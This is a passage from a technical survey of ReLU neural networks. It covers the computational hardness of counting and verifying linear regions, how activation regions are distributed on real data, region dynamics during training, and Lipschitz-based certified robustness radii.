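If the boundaries of a one-layer network are in general position, the binomial formula gives the number of regions directly. Otherwise there are fewer regions, and counting them requires working out which boundaries meet where. For example, three lines through one point make six regions instead of seven.

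Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting regions exactly is #P-hard for networks with one hidden layer, under all six definitions of a region. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions, where each solution is quick to check. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P, and few researchers expect one to have a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time is at most a fixed power of the input's length.

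The hardness proof starts from the problem of counting the pieces into which a set of hyperplanes through the origin divides space, which is already known to be #P-hard. It uses a point that lies on none of the hyperplanes and a network with one unit for each hyperplane, active on the side containing that point. The network adds up the units' outputs. Each piece then has its own activation pattern and its own affine function, so the network has exactly as many regions as there are pieces. Nobody knows whether a fast algorithm could approximate the number of regions for one hidden layer.

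Deciding whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one region is much easier. It has more than one activation region if any first-layer unit has a nonzero weight. Under the four definitions based on the function, the bends of different units can cancel, as in max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x. A polynomial-time algorithm therefore groups the units that share a boundary and checks whether their changes of slope add up to zero. This method does not work once there is a second hidden layer.

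### A network with a hidden exception

SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment, which is a choice of true or false for each variable that makes the formula true. The formula consists of clauses joined by "and", and each clause is a list of variables or negated variables joined by "or". SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check. It is also NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, which is the conjecture P ≠ NP.

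Stargalla and colleagues turn any such formula into a network with two hidden layers whose output is zero everywhere except close to the satisfying assignments. Their example is

(not x₁) and (x₁ or x₂)

With 1 for true and 0 for false, the only satisfying assignment is (0, 1). The network is

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 1/3 + T(x₁, x₂) − max(0, x₁) − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂))

The last two terms are penalties, one for each clause. At a corner of the unit square, a penalty is 1 if the assignment breaks the clause and 0 otherwise. T subtracts the distance from each of x₁ and x₂ to the nearer of 0 and 1, so it is zero at the corners and negative everywhere else.

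| Input | T | Penalty for (not x₁) | Penalty for (x₁ or x₂) | Sum inside the last ReLU | Output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.67 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.67 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.67 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.17 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

T is necessary because fractional inputs can otherwise avoid every penalty. For example, no assignment satisfies all four two-variable clauses from (x₁ or x₂) to (not x₁ or not x₂), but at (0.5, 0.5) all four penalties are zero. Without T, the network would have a bump there even though the formula has no solution.

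For n variables, the constant 1/3 becomes ε = 1/(n + 1). If any input is at least ε away from both 0 and 1, T cancels the constant and the output is zero. That leaves a small box around each corner. If the corner breaks a clause, the penalty there is 1. Moving each of up to n variables by at most ε leaves the penalty at least 1 − nε = ε, so it cancels the constant throughout the box. At a satisfying corner, nothing cancels the constant, so the output is ε. The network is therefore zero everywhere if and only if the formula has no satisfying assignment.

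Suppose an auditor samples points and records a local explanation at each. If no sample lands on the bump, the output and its gradient are zero at every sampled point. The explanation "always zero" is then exact on the activation region around each point, and a certificate that the output stays zero there is valid. In the two-variable example, the bump fills about 1.9 percent of the unit square, so 100 random samples would probably find it. With 20 variables, each bump fills less than 10⁻²⁶ of the unit cube. Random sampling would almost certainly miss it, but someone who knew the construction could test all one million or so corners. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, the network has only 801 hidden units, but the cube has about 10³⁰ corners, too many to test.

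The auditor can read every weight of such a network, and each is 0, ±1 or ±2, but finding the exception is still as hard as SAT. Deciding whether a network with two hidden layers has more than one region is therefore NP-complete under the four definitions based on the function. An earlier proof by Wang required networks whose depth grows with the number of inputs.

How much the exception matters depends on which inputs the network receives. If they are spread evenly over the cube, "always zero" is correct on nearly every input for a formula with 20 variables and one satisfying assignment. If users of the two-variable network enter only zeros and ones, and all four combinations are equally common, "always zero" is wrong a quarter of the time.

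An auditor who finds an exception can prove it by running the network on that input, but there may be no short proof that no exceptions exist. Stargalla and colleagues show that, for any fixed number of hidden layers from two up, deciding whether two networks compute the same function is coNP-complete, even if one of them always outputs zero. Checking that even the explanation g = 0 matches a network on all inputs can therefore be as hard as proving a formula unsatisfiable.

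### Approximate counting

Even a rough count of the regions, enough to reveal that something is hidden, is hard to compute. Stargalla and colleagues add a third hidden layer to reshape the bumps so that each satisfying assignment creates exactly 2ⁿ open connected regions, where n is the number of inputs. A formula with k satisfying assignments gives 1 + k·2ⁿ regions, and an unsatisfiable one gives a single region. With 20 variables, the network therefore has either one region or at least 1,048,577. An algorithm that never overestimated the number, and always reported at least a millionth of it, would distinguish these cases and so solve SAT for 20-variable formulas. In general, it is NP-hard to guarantee an estimate that never exceeds the true number and always reaches a given share of it, if that share is larger than 1/(2ⁿ + 1).

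For networks with two hidden layers, the researchers place copies of the hidden-exception network side by side, each with its own inputs. If the formula is satisfiable, each copy has at least two affine functions, so k copies have at least 2ᵏ combinations. An unsatisfiable formula again gives one region.

A program can count activation, proper activation and affine regions exactly by testing the possibilities one by one. This takes exponential time but little memory, since the program stores little more than a counter. For convex regions, it is unclear whether any exact counting algorithm is guaranteed to finish.

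### Networks with few inputs

The hidden-exception network becomes hard to check as the number of inputs grows. Many control systems have only a few inputs, so a checking method that works well in low dimensions would still be useful.

One such method is to visit every region. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units has at most 166,751 regions if it has three inputs, but the limit rises to about 19 trillion with ten inputs. In general, with d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of w units each, the number of regions grows at most in proportion to w^((ℓ−1)d). A running time such as 2ᵈ·N², where N is the length of the network's description, would be much better. The number of inputs would affect only the factor 2ᵈ and not the exponent of N, so large networks with few inputs would stay manageable. Problems with an algorithm of this kind are called fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT.

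Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) give strong evidence against such an algorithm in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. They study whether a network's output is ever positive, a basic question in verification. Their proof starts from the clique problem, which asks whether a graph contains k points all connected to one another. They translate a version of it into a one-hidden-layer network whose number of inputs grows only in proportion to k. Checking for a positive output is therefore W[1]-hard, meaning that an FPT algorithm for it would also give one for the clique problem, which few researchers expect. Each additional hidden layer raises the problem to a higher level of the W hierarchy.

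Froese and colleagues obtain similar results for the global Lipschitz constant. Calculating it exactly is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, and even approximating it within any fixed factor is NP-hard for networks with two or more. It is still possible to compute upper bounds, but no fast method can guarantee that they are close to the true constant for every network.

Checking a deep network can be hard even when it has only one input. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and at most four units per layer, it is NP-complete to decide whether the output ever equals zero, and coNP-complete to decide whether the output always stays between −1/8 and 1/8. ExactLine can efficiently divide a line of inputs into segments on which the network is linear when the number of layers is fixed, but the folding example shows that the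 number of segments can double with each layer.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness rules out polynomial-time algorithms if P ≠ NP, but it doesn't show how slow the best algorithm must be. To estimate that, researchers long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. 3-SAT is the version of SAT with at most three literals per clause. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in time 2^(cn).

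OpenAI refuted ETH on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic released an independent refutation later that month. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as 2 to the power of a constant times

n · log log n / √(log n)

This exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. If the constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, it would equal n at n = 65,536 and still be about two-thirds of n at n = 2¹⁰⁰.

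Two results about regions lost their support when ETH was refuted. Stargalla and colleagues had used ETH to show that no algorithm can decide whether a network with n inputs has more than one region in time 2^(o(n)), where o(n) is anything that grows more slowly than n. Froese and colleagues had concluded, in a version dated September 2026, that enumerating the regions is essentially optimal. The refutation removes the reason for thinking that no faster algorithm exists for either problem, but it doesn't provide one, because the proofs translate logic or clique problems into networks and not the other way around.

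Brunner and colleagues propose a return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt published in 1990. They prove that SH is equivalent to the claim that, for every constant δ > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−δ)). SH excludes an exponent of n^0.99 but allows n / log n, so it is compatible with the new algorithms. Brunner and colleagues also give a general rule for converting old lower bounds into ones with a slightly smaller exponent. Their examples don't include neural networks, but the rule applies to the hidden-exception network, which has one input per variable. Under SH, no algorithm running in time 2^(n^(1−δ)), even with an extra factor polynomial in the network's size, can decide whether such networks have more than one region.

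SH is too coarse to restore the claim about enumeration. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes a more suitable assumption by Szeider, the k×k Clique Hypothesis. The task is to find a clique with one point from each row in a graph whose points form a k×k grid. Trying every combination takes about kᵏ = 2^(k log k) steps, and the hypothesis is that no algorithm solves the problem in 2^(o(k log k)) steps. This implies that no algorithm finds cliques of size k among n points in time F(k)·n^(o(k)), for any computable function F. Because Froese and colleagues' translation keeps the number of inputs proportional to k, the lower bound for enumeration would then hold again for networks of any fixed depth.

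| Result | Assumption | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm counts regions exactly, even with one hidden layer | #P-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm | Unchanged |
| No polynomial-time algorithm decides whether a network with two hidden layers has more than one region | P ≠ NP | Unchanged |
| No FPT algorithm, with the number of inputs as parameter, decides whether the output is ever positive | FPT ≠ W[1] | Unchanged |
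| No algorithm with time 2^(o(n)) decides whether there is more than one region | ETH | Lost; SH gives a slightly weaker bound |
| Enumerating regions is essentially optimal | ETH | Lost; the k×k Clique Hypothesis would restore it |

Molter also recovers many ETH-based bounds for graph problems from FPT ≠ W[1] alone, though these bounds rule out only algorithms that meet an extra technical condition. FPT ≠ W[1] is a weaker assumption than the k×k Clique Hypothesis, which implies it. The new hypotheses could also fail. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refutes another assumption of this type and lists two more, the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, that were refuted around the same time.

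### Random noise and trained networks

Researchers construct the networks that are hard to check by hand, whereas real networks are trained. The difficulty might depend on exact relationships among the weights that training would never produce. If so, adding a little random noise to the weights should make the networks easy to check.

In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) examines whether small random changes to a network make it easier to verify. An adversary chooses a network with weights between −1 and 1. Every weight and constant then receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, and is rounded. The verifier must decide correctly whether the output stays at or below a threshold for all inputs between 0 and 1. Soltanalian proves that, even with one hidden layer, no verifier can do this in polynomial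 time on average for every starting network, unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time with a small chance of error.

The proof again encodes a formula, this time so that the network's largest output is exactly (m − u)/3, where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest number of them that any assignment breaks. It uses only formulas that are satisfiable or in which every assignment breaks at least a tenth of the clauses. Telling these two kinds apart is already NP-hard. The largest output is m/3 for the first kind and at most 0.3m for the second, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a gap of at least m/60 on each side. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but at this noise level it is nearly always smaller than the gap. The chance that noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is less than 0.04 percent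 for the formulas in the proof.

The hidden-exception network doesn't have this protection. Its bump has height 1/(n + 1), which shrinks as the network grows, so noise of a fixed size could erase the bump or create new ones. In Soltanalian's calculations for networks made of identical blocks, the tolerable noise stays at about 0.0011 from one block to 128 when every block contributes to the gap, but falls from 0.0012 to 0.0000085 when only one block does. Robust hardness is therefore proved for networks with a large difference in output, but it remains open whether small, isolated exceptions stay hard to find after noise is added.

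The theorem is still about the worst possible starting network, and Soltanalian makes no claim about typical trained networks, which may be easier to verify. Fast verification may be possible when there are few inputs and a fixed number of layers, when few units can switch within the allowed inputs, or when training leaves a large margin. Practical verifiers succeed on many trained networks, at least in small neighborhoods.

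A margin can make the hidden-exception network much easier to verify. If we lower the constant inside its last ReLU from ε to 0, the ReLU's input is never positive, because T is at most zero and the penalties only subtract. The output is then zero for every input and every formula, and an auditor can prove this by checking the terms one at a time, without solving SAT.

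## Measurements of where real inputs fall among the regions

If most real inputs fall in a few of a network's regions, local explanations gathered from training data would cover most new inputs exactly. Researchers can test this by recording the activation patterns for a set of inputs and counting the distinct ones.

### One region per image

He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, did this for image classifiers. If n examples fall in m different activation regions, their redundancy ratio is

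(n − m) / n

Five images in four regions give a ratio of 0.2. The ratio is 0 if every example has a region to itself and close to 1 if nearly all the examples share a few regions.

The ratio was almost zero for common image networks (VGG, ResNet, ResNeXt and DenseNet designs with 18 to 34 layers on MNIST, and VGG and ResNet designs with 18 to 32 layers on CIFAR-10). In networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, however, the ratio fell from near 1 at three units, the narrowest width, to almost 0 as the width increased toward 100. This fits the OpenBox experiments, where many pictures shared a region in networks with only ten hidden units.

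Inputs can fall in separate regions even without training. An untrained network also had a ratio of almost 0 on MNIST, because its random boundaries already divided the input space finely enough to separate the digit images. Training mainly changes which images have similar patterns. He and colleagues classified MNIST images by looking up those with the most similar patterns, with 98.6 to 99.5 percent accuracy for the deep networks. Pattern-based classification worked poorly with untrained networks.

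### The chance of landing in an occupied region

He and colleagues calculated the redundancy ratio within the training set or within the test set, so it doesn't directly measure how many test images land in training regions. But it does limit a closely related number, the proportion of examples that share a region, to at most twice the ratio. This is because a region that holds k examples, with k at least 2, adds k − 1 to n − m, and k is never more than 2(k − 1).

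Training doesn't use the test images, so any one of them can be treated as a new input. On average, the chance that a new input lands in a region containing at least one of n − 1 test images is therefore also at most twice the ratio. That chance is the combined local mass of n − 1 explanations, each covering the activation region of one test image. The argument isn't strictly valid for training images, because the network's boundaries depend on them.

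*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports m/n, which is 1 minus the redundancy ratio, for held-out data. On a medical dataset with 114 held-out cases, m/n was 0.900 and 0.961 for two designs with 25 units per layer, so a new case would have at most about a 20 percent or 8 percent chance, respectively, of landing in a region that the others occupy. The paper also tested networks with three hidden layers on MNIST images compressed to between 2 and 20 numbers. With at least 10 numbers per image and 25 or 50 units per layer, nearly every test image had its own region. Networks with layers of 3 to 7 units put many images in the same region. Like He and colleagues, the paper reports that nearly every data point has its own region in convolutional and residual networks.

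An explanation might still be roughly right in another region if the two affine functions are similar. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* looked for such cases by merging regions that had the same units on in the last hidden layer and whose matrices differed by no more than a chosen fraction of their average size. Even with that fraction set to one half, merging made almost no difference for networks with 50 units per layer, since nearly every region had a distinct matrix. Merging had a clear effect for networks with 15 or fewer units per layer. These matrices describe the last hidden layer, so the final class scores could be more alike across regions than the matrices are.

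### Regions away from the data

He and colleagues found a redundancy ratio above 0.8 for random inputs. They hypothesize that training shrinks the regions near the data and leaves distant regions mostly unchanged.

To measure a region's size, they chose a random direction and found the longest line segment in that direction that fits inside the region. They averaged these lengths over the regions of 600 test images. Wider networks had shorter segments. In networks with one hidden layer of 50 to 70 units, the segments were generally shorter for digits than for random inputs, as the hypothesis predicts.

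The ratio of 0.8 is weaker evidence because the random inputs would share regions more often than the digits even if all regions were the same size. The researchers describe these inputs as uniform draws from a ball of radius 1 around the origin, which is the all-black image. In 784 dimensions, two such points are usually about 1.4 apart, whereas two MNIST digits are about 10 apart. The segment lengths don't have this problem, but they apply only to regions close to the all-black image. An explanation for one of these random inputs covers more space than an explanation for a digit, though it probably covers very few real images.

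### Estimating errors in empty regions

*Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (Ji, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) reports that test inputs to deep networks "overwhelmingly" produce activation patterns that no training example produced, but gives no percentage. The paper's goal was to estimate how reliable the network is on such inputs.

The obvious approach is to treat each region separately. If region i contains Nᵢ training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

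expected error ≤ observed error + √(ln(2/δ) / (2Nᵢ))

The last term is infinite for a region with no examples. With one example and δ = 0.05, it is 1.36, which is still too large to be informative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 takes 185 examples in the same region.

Ji and colleagues therefore use evidence from other regions. They compare two patterns by their Hamming distance H, the number of units that are on in one and off in the other, and give the other region the weight

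k = exp(−H² / (2ρ²))

ρ sets how quickly the weight decreases as patterns differ in more units. For their ResNet-50 network, they usually chose ρ = 16. A training example whose pattern differs in 16 units then counts 61 percent as much as one with the same pattern, and one that differs in 48 units counts 1 percent as much.

Adding up these weights over all training examples, and scaling the results so that they sum to 1 over all patterns, gives each region a density pᵢ. The new bound is

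expected smoothed error ≤ observed smoothed error + (1/pᵢ) · √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

where N is the size of the whole training set. The smoothed error combines errors from all regions, with the most weight on similar patterns. The bound is finite even for an empty region, because pᵢ is positive.

But the bound applies to the smoothed error, which can differ from the region's own error even with unlimited data. Ji and colleagues argue that the smoothing is reasonable because regions share many weights. The bound is also very loose, usually far above 1, because M units have 2ᴹ possible patterns and most densities are therefore tiny. The researchers use the bound's logarithm to rank inputs by reliability, which doesn't require the bound to be close to the true error.

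They also made two simplifications for deep networks. They used only the pattern of the last ReLU layer, so each of their regions contains many true linear regions. They also treated all 2ᴹ patterns as possible, because finding which ones occur would take too long. Results from He and colleagues give some support to the first simplification. In networks with five hidden layers, more images shared a pattern when the pattern came from a later layer alone, and the last layer's pattern predicted the class about as well as the full pattern.

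Ji and colleagues tested the ranking on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes, and SVHN, a set of house number photographs. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image ranks as less reliable than a random CIFAR-10 test image; guessing gives 0.5. Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes, and cluster distance measures how far an input's internal representation lies from the nearest group of training examples.

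| Method | CIFAR-100, VGG16 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | SVHN, VGG16 | SVHN, ResNet-50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Region bound | 0.858 | 0.862 | 0.886 | 0.915 |
| Cluster distance | 0.862 | 0.867 | 0.870 | 0.892 |
| Entropy | 0.853 | 0.822 | 0.869 | 0.858 |

The ranking also helped find mistakes on familiar data. For a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-100, discarding the inputs with the highest bounds raised accuracy on the rest from 70.4 to 90.4 percent, averaged over many cutoffs, including strict ones that keep few images. Ranking by the entropy of the output probabilities gave 89.5 percent on the same network, and on ResNet-50 it did better than the region bound, with 91.6 percent compared with 90.2. Most of the improvement is therefore available from the output probabilities alone.

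The method wrongly ranked some unfamiliar images as reliable, and these tended to look like CIFAR-10 classes. None of the network's labels is correct for such an image, so a good rank can be misleading. Later detectors, such as the one in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), also use activation patterns.

### Region counts during training

Regions near the data change size during training, sometimes long after the network has learned its task. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, tracked this with an approximate count:

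1. Choose several random perpendicular directions (usually 25) and place a point at a small distance r from the input on both sides along each.
2. Run these points through the first layer and count the units that are on for some points and off for others.
3. Pass the points to the next layer and repeat.

Each unit counted has a boundary that passes between the points. The method works best for small r, because deeper layers distort larger neighborhoods.

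In a four-layer network with 200 units per layer, trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the number of region boundaries near the training images fell, rose, and then fell again from about step 10,000. Around the same time, the network began to resist adversarial examples. An exact map of a two-dimensional slice showed that boundaries had moved away from the training images and gathered near the decision boundary, which Humayun and colleagues call region migration. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 also became more robust after about 10,000 steps, and by step 200,000 it was nearly as accurate on adversarial examples as on ordinary images.

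The late improvement depends on how the network is built. Humayun and colleagues did not find it in networks with batch normalization, a common component that rescales a unit's values using averages over a batch of examples, and they removed this component from the ResNet-18. Their robustness figures come from a particular attack, so they don't prove that other small changes to an input would fail to cause errors.

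*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) again shows region migration in an MNIST network with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) found that region counts also depend on the training objective. They counted regions in a plane through three images from different classes. After 100 epochs, an ordinary MNIST classifier had 12,817 regions and 88 percent accuracy. SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same image, had 4,297 regions and about 84 percent accuracy. A method that also compares images but uses labels needed about 7,200 regions to reach the same accuracy as SimCLR. Region sizes measured on one network therefore may not apply to another, even if both have the same design, data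 and accuracy.

### Local complexity

*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2025) gives a mathematical account of these changes. It defines local complexity as the average density of region boundaries around inputs from the data distribution. This density is the expected number of boundaries per unit of length when there is one input variable, and the expected boundary area per unit of volume when there are more. Humayun and colleagues use the same name for their count.

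An exact count can jump after a tiny change in the weights, so Patel and Montúfar add a little random noise to each unit's constant and take the average. If the noise has standard deviation σ, local complexity is approximately

LC ≈ the sum over units of the average of ‖∇z(x)‖ · φ(z(x))

where z is a unit's pre-activation and φ is the density of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The formula leaves out units with no active path to the output. A unit adds most where z is close to zero and its gradient is large. The distance to the nearest wall, |z| / ‖∇z‖, depends on the same two quantities.

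The earlier two-unit network, max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1), has boundaries at 0 and 1. With σ = 0.1, the density is about 4 boundaries per unit of length at x = 1, but only 0.00003 at x = 0.5, midway between them.

Patel and Montúfar also relate local complexity to total variation, which they define as the average size of the network's gradient over the data. After rearrangement, their theorem has the form

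total variation ≤ (C / (L·c)) · (LC + correction terms)

Here L is the number of layers, c depends on the noise, and C is the largest Lipschitz constant among the parts of the network that follow each layer. If C stays fixed, having few boundaries near the data limits the network's average steepness there.

A small enough total variation guarantees robustness for a classifier with one input variable. Suppose the class changes when the output crosses zero, and the output at x is above γ. To change the class within distance ε of x, the output must fall by more than γ. If the data density is at least q throughout that interval, the fall adds more than q·γ to the total variation. A total variation of at most q·γ therefore rules out adversarial examples within ε of x. The proof doesn't extend to images, because in many dimensions the output can fall steeply along a narrow path that adds almost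 nothing to the total variation.

The experiments partly agree with the theory. Patel and Montúfar trained a four-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images, starting from weights twice the usual size. Late in training, local complexity and total variation fell and robustness rose. They measured the first two on test images, so the network became flatter around new digits as well as training examples. When the network started from weights of the usual size, local complexity again fell and robustness rose, but total variation sometimes increased. Patel and Montúfar suggest that C had grown, which the theorem allows. Total variation therefore can't fully explain the gain in robustness. Similar trends appeared on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ordinary photographs, but the evidence is more limited because fully connected networks perform poorly on those images.

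### Smooth activations and attention

Many modern networks have no exact linear regions. One reason is that they often replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU:

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

A GELU unit outputs zΦ(z), a weighted average of the "on" output z and the "off" output 0. The weight on z, Φ(z), is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At z = 3, the output is 2.996, almost the same as a ReLU's output of 3. Near zero, the slope changes continuously.

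A gradient then describes the network exactly at only one point, and its error grows with distance. For a single GELU unit, the tangent line is off by at most about 0.4·d² at distance d. A similar guarantee for a whole network requires a limit on the network's curvature, which is one of the conditions under which Günther and colleagues found gradients informative.

Researchers have adapted activation patterns and region counts to networks with smooth activations. *Zero-Shot Neural Network Evaluation with Sample-Wise Activation Patterns* (2026) sorts each GELU output into two or three categories. The resulting patterns can be compared like ReLU patterns, but inputs with the same pattern no longer share one affine function. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) describes the Linear Mapping Number, which equals the number of linear regions in simple examples and also applies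 to smooth networks. It is 2 to the power of an entropy, so it measures an effective number of linear pieces. It continues to fall after the training loss has leveled off, as region counts do.

Transformers, the design behind most language models, have two further sources of curvature. An attention layer computes a weighted sum of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word):

output = a₁·Vx₁ + a₂·Vx₂ + … + aₙ·Vxₙ

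V is a fixed matrix, and the weights a come from a softmax of scores that depend on the vectors x. The output would be linear in x if the weights were fixed, but they change with the input, so the layer has no linear regions. Layer normalization is also nonlinear, because it divides each vector by a measure of its own size.

A transformer with ReLUs still has exact regions inside each feed-forward layer, which applies a small ordinary network to each token's vector. An explanation on one of these regions describes how that layer transforms its input, but not how the text produced that input or what later layers do with the result. Text is also discrete, so a small enough ball around the vectors for one sentence contains no other sentence. An explanation or certificate that covers only this ball does not directly apply to new text.

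### The polytope lens

The polytope lens, proposed in 2022, applies the geometry of regions to the inside of language models and image classifiers. A polytope is a shape with flat sides, such as an activation region. The lens uses groups of neighboring polytopes as the basic elements for describing what a network has learned, while most interpretability research uses single units or directions, which are weighted combinations of units. A direction may lose its meaning when the activations become larger or smaller and other units switch. The researchers hoped that polytope boundaries would show where this happens.

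They tested the idea on GPT-2 small, a language model, by grouping similar activations from its feed-forward layers. Most groups had one clear meaning, such as DNA sequences or a particular emotion. Grouping by on/off patterns alone also gave meaningful results, though these patterns don't mark exact linear regions because GPT-2 uses GELU. They also extracted 64 directions from one layer, expecting that some might change meaning across polytopes. Most had a single meaning, which suggests that the simpler description, using directions without polytopes, often works.

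Two more tests used an image classifier. In the first, the researchers found slightly more boundaries per unit of distance between images of different classes than between images of the same class, and the difference was clearer in later layers. In the second, they enlarged the activations for an image until the predicted class changed. They expected many boundaries where this happened, but most boundaries lay closer to the origin, and the class often changed in areas with few boundaries. A prediction can therefore be unstable even where there are few boundaries, because a single affine function with a steep slope can also change the class.

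One critic argued that training should favor directions because layer normalization rescales the activations each time a layer reads them. Rescaling preserves a vector's direction but can move the vector into another polytope. The researchers agreed that the objection was reasonable, but replied that the two descriptions can agree, since a polytope whose boundaries all pass through the origin contains every rescaled copy of its points.

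The same critic questioned the evidence from GPT-2, because a model that has learned its task should give similar inputs similar activations whether or not polytopes matter. Stronger evidence would be a single direction whose values split into several ranges, each with its own meaning. Another reader asked how polytopes could help combine features, such as adding "a sunny day" to a picture of a duck. With directions, one can add the two vectors. The researchers had no equivalent method for polytopes and considered this a major open problem.

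Later work gives some evidence that these training dynamics also occur in transformers. Humayun and colleagues found region migration in the GELU layers of a transformer that learned modular addition (addition with wraparound, as on a clock). They also trained a 12-layer GPT-style model to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. In that model, the number of region boundaries near the data began to fall a second time before test accuracy peaked, and kept falling as the model became more resistant to small changes in its token vectors.

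*Less is More* (2025) measured local dimension instead, roughly the number of independent directions in which a model's representations vary near a given point. The researchers trained a model on addition modulo 197, using between 10 and 50 percent of the possible sums. Local dimension on the training data rose at first in every run. It later dropped sharply in the runs that learned to solve unseen sums, but stayed mostly flat in the two that didn't, which used only 10 and 15 percent of the sums. In this setting, local dimension on training examples indicated whether the model would generalize, but not which new sums it would get right.

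## Local Lipschitz bounds and certified radii

An exact explanation holds only within its activation region, but a bound on slopes can hold across many regions. If the gap between two class scores is 2 and can shrink by at most 4 per unit of distance, it stays positive for every input less than half a unit away, regardless of how many region boundaries lie in between.

### From slopes to a radius

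A straight line between two inputs x and x′ crosses one linear region after another. Inside each region, the output changes by at most the gradient's length times the step's length. Adding up the pieces gives

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ (largest gradient norm along the line) · ‖x′ − x‖

For a ReLU network, the local Lipschitz constant on a ball is the largest gradient norm among the full-dimensional linear regions that meet the ball's interior. The line segment between any two points in the ball stays inside it, so the output changes along the segment no faster than this norm. No smaller constant works, because in the steepest region the output changes at exactly this rate along the direction of steepest ascent.

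In a classifier, what matters is the difference between the score of the predicted class c and the score of another class j, s(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x). The margin m is the smallest such difference at x. Suppose L bounds the slope of every one of these differences on a ball of radius R around x. For any change δ no longer than R,

s(x + δ) ≥ m − L·‖δ‖

The right side is positive as long as ‖δ‖ is below m/L, so the prediction cannot change within the certified radius

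r = min(R, m/L)

With m = 2 and L = 4 on a ball of radius 1, r is 0.5. A global bound of 40 holds at every distance, so R no longer limits r, but r is only 0.05. If the gradient at x has norm 1, using that norm as L would give a radius of 2, but the norm is a valid bound only within the region containing x. If the nearest wall of that region is 0.1 away, the gradient certifies a radius of 0.1.

The certified radius r also depends on the ball's radius R. A smaller ball meets fewer regions, so L may be lower. If L falls to 3 on a ball of radius 0.6, the certified radius rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Shrinking the ball further would reduce the certified radius, since r can never exceed R.

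The earlier two-input network, f(x, y) = max(−y, min(0, −x)), has slope at most 1 everywhere. Suppose the answer is "yes" when f < 0. At (3, 2.9), f is −2.9, so the slope bound guarantees that the answer stays "yes" at every point less than 2.9 away. The explanation "the output is −y" fails just beyond the line y = x, which is 0.07 away. The certified region extends past that line and reaches y = 0, where the answer changes.

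Many tools bound the slope of the whole vector of scores instead of the differences between scores. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), gives the radius for that case as m/(√2·L). The √2 appears because one score can fall while another rises, so their difference can change by up to √2 times the length of the vector's change. For m = 2 and L = 4, the radius is 0.35.

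### Ways to bound the slope

Exact Lipschitz constants are NP-hard to compute, so most methods compute an upper bound instead. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews the main methods. The table shows their results for the two-unit network f(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) on inputs between −0.1 and 1.1, where the true constant is 1.

| Method | Result | Proven bound? | Cost |
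|---|---:|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 3.16 | Yes | Very low |
| Semidefinite program | 2 | Yes | High |
| Bound propagation | 2 | Yes | Moderate |
| Mixed-integer program | 1 | Yes, and exact | Exponential in the worst case |
| Sampled gradients | 1 | No | Low |

**Products of layer norms.** Multiplying by a matrix stretches distances by at most its largest singular value, called the spectral norm, and a ReLU never stretches them. The product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. In the example, the two layers have norms √2 and √5, so the bound is √10 ≈ 3.16.

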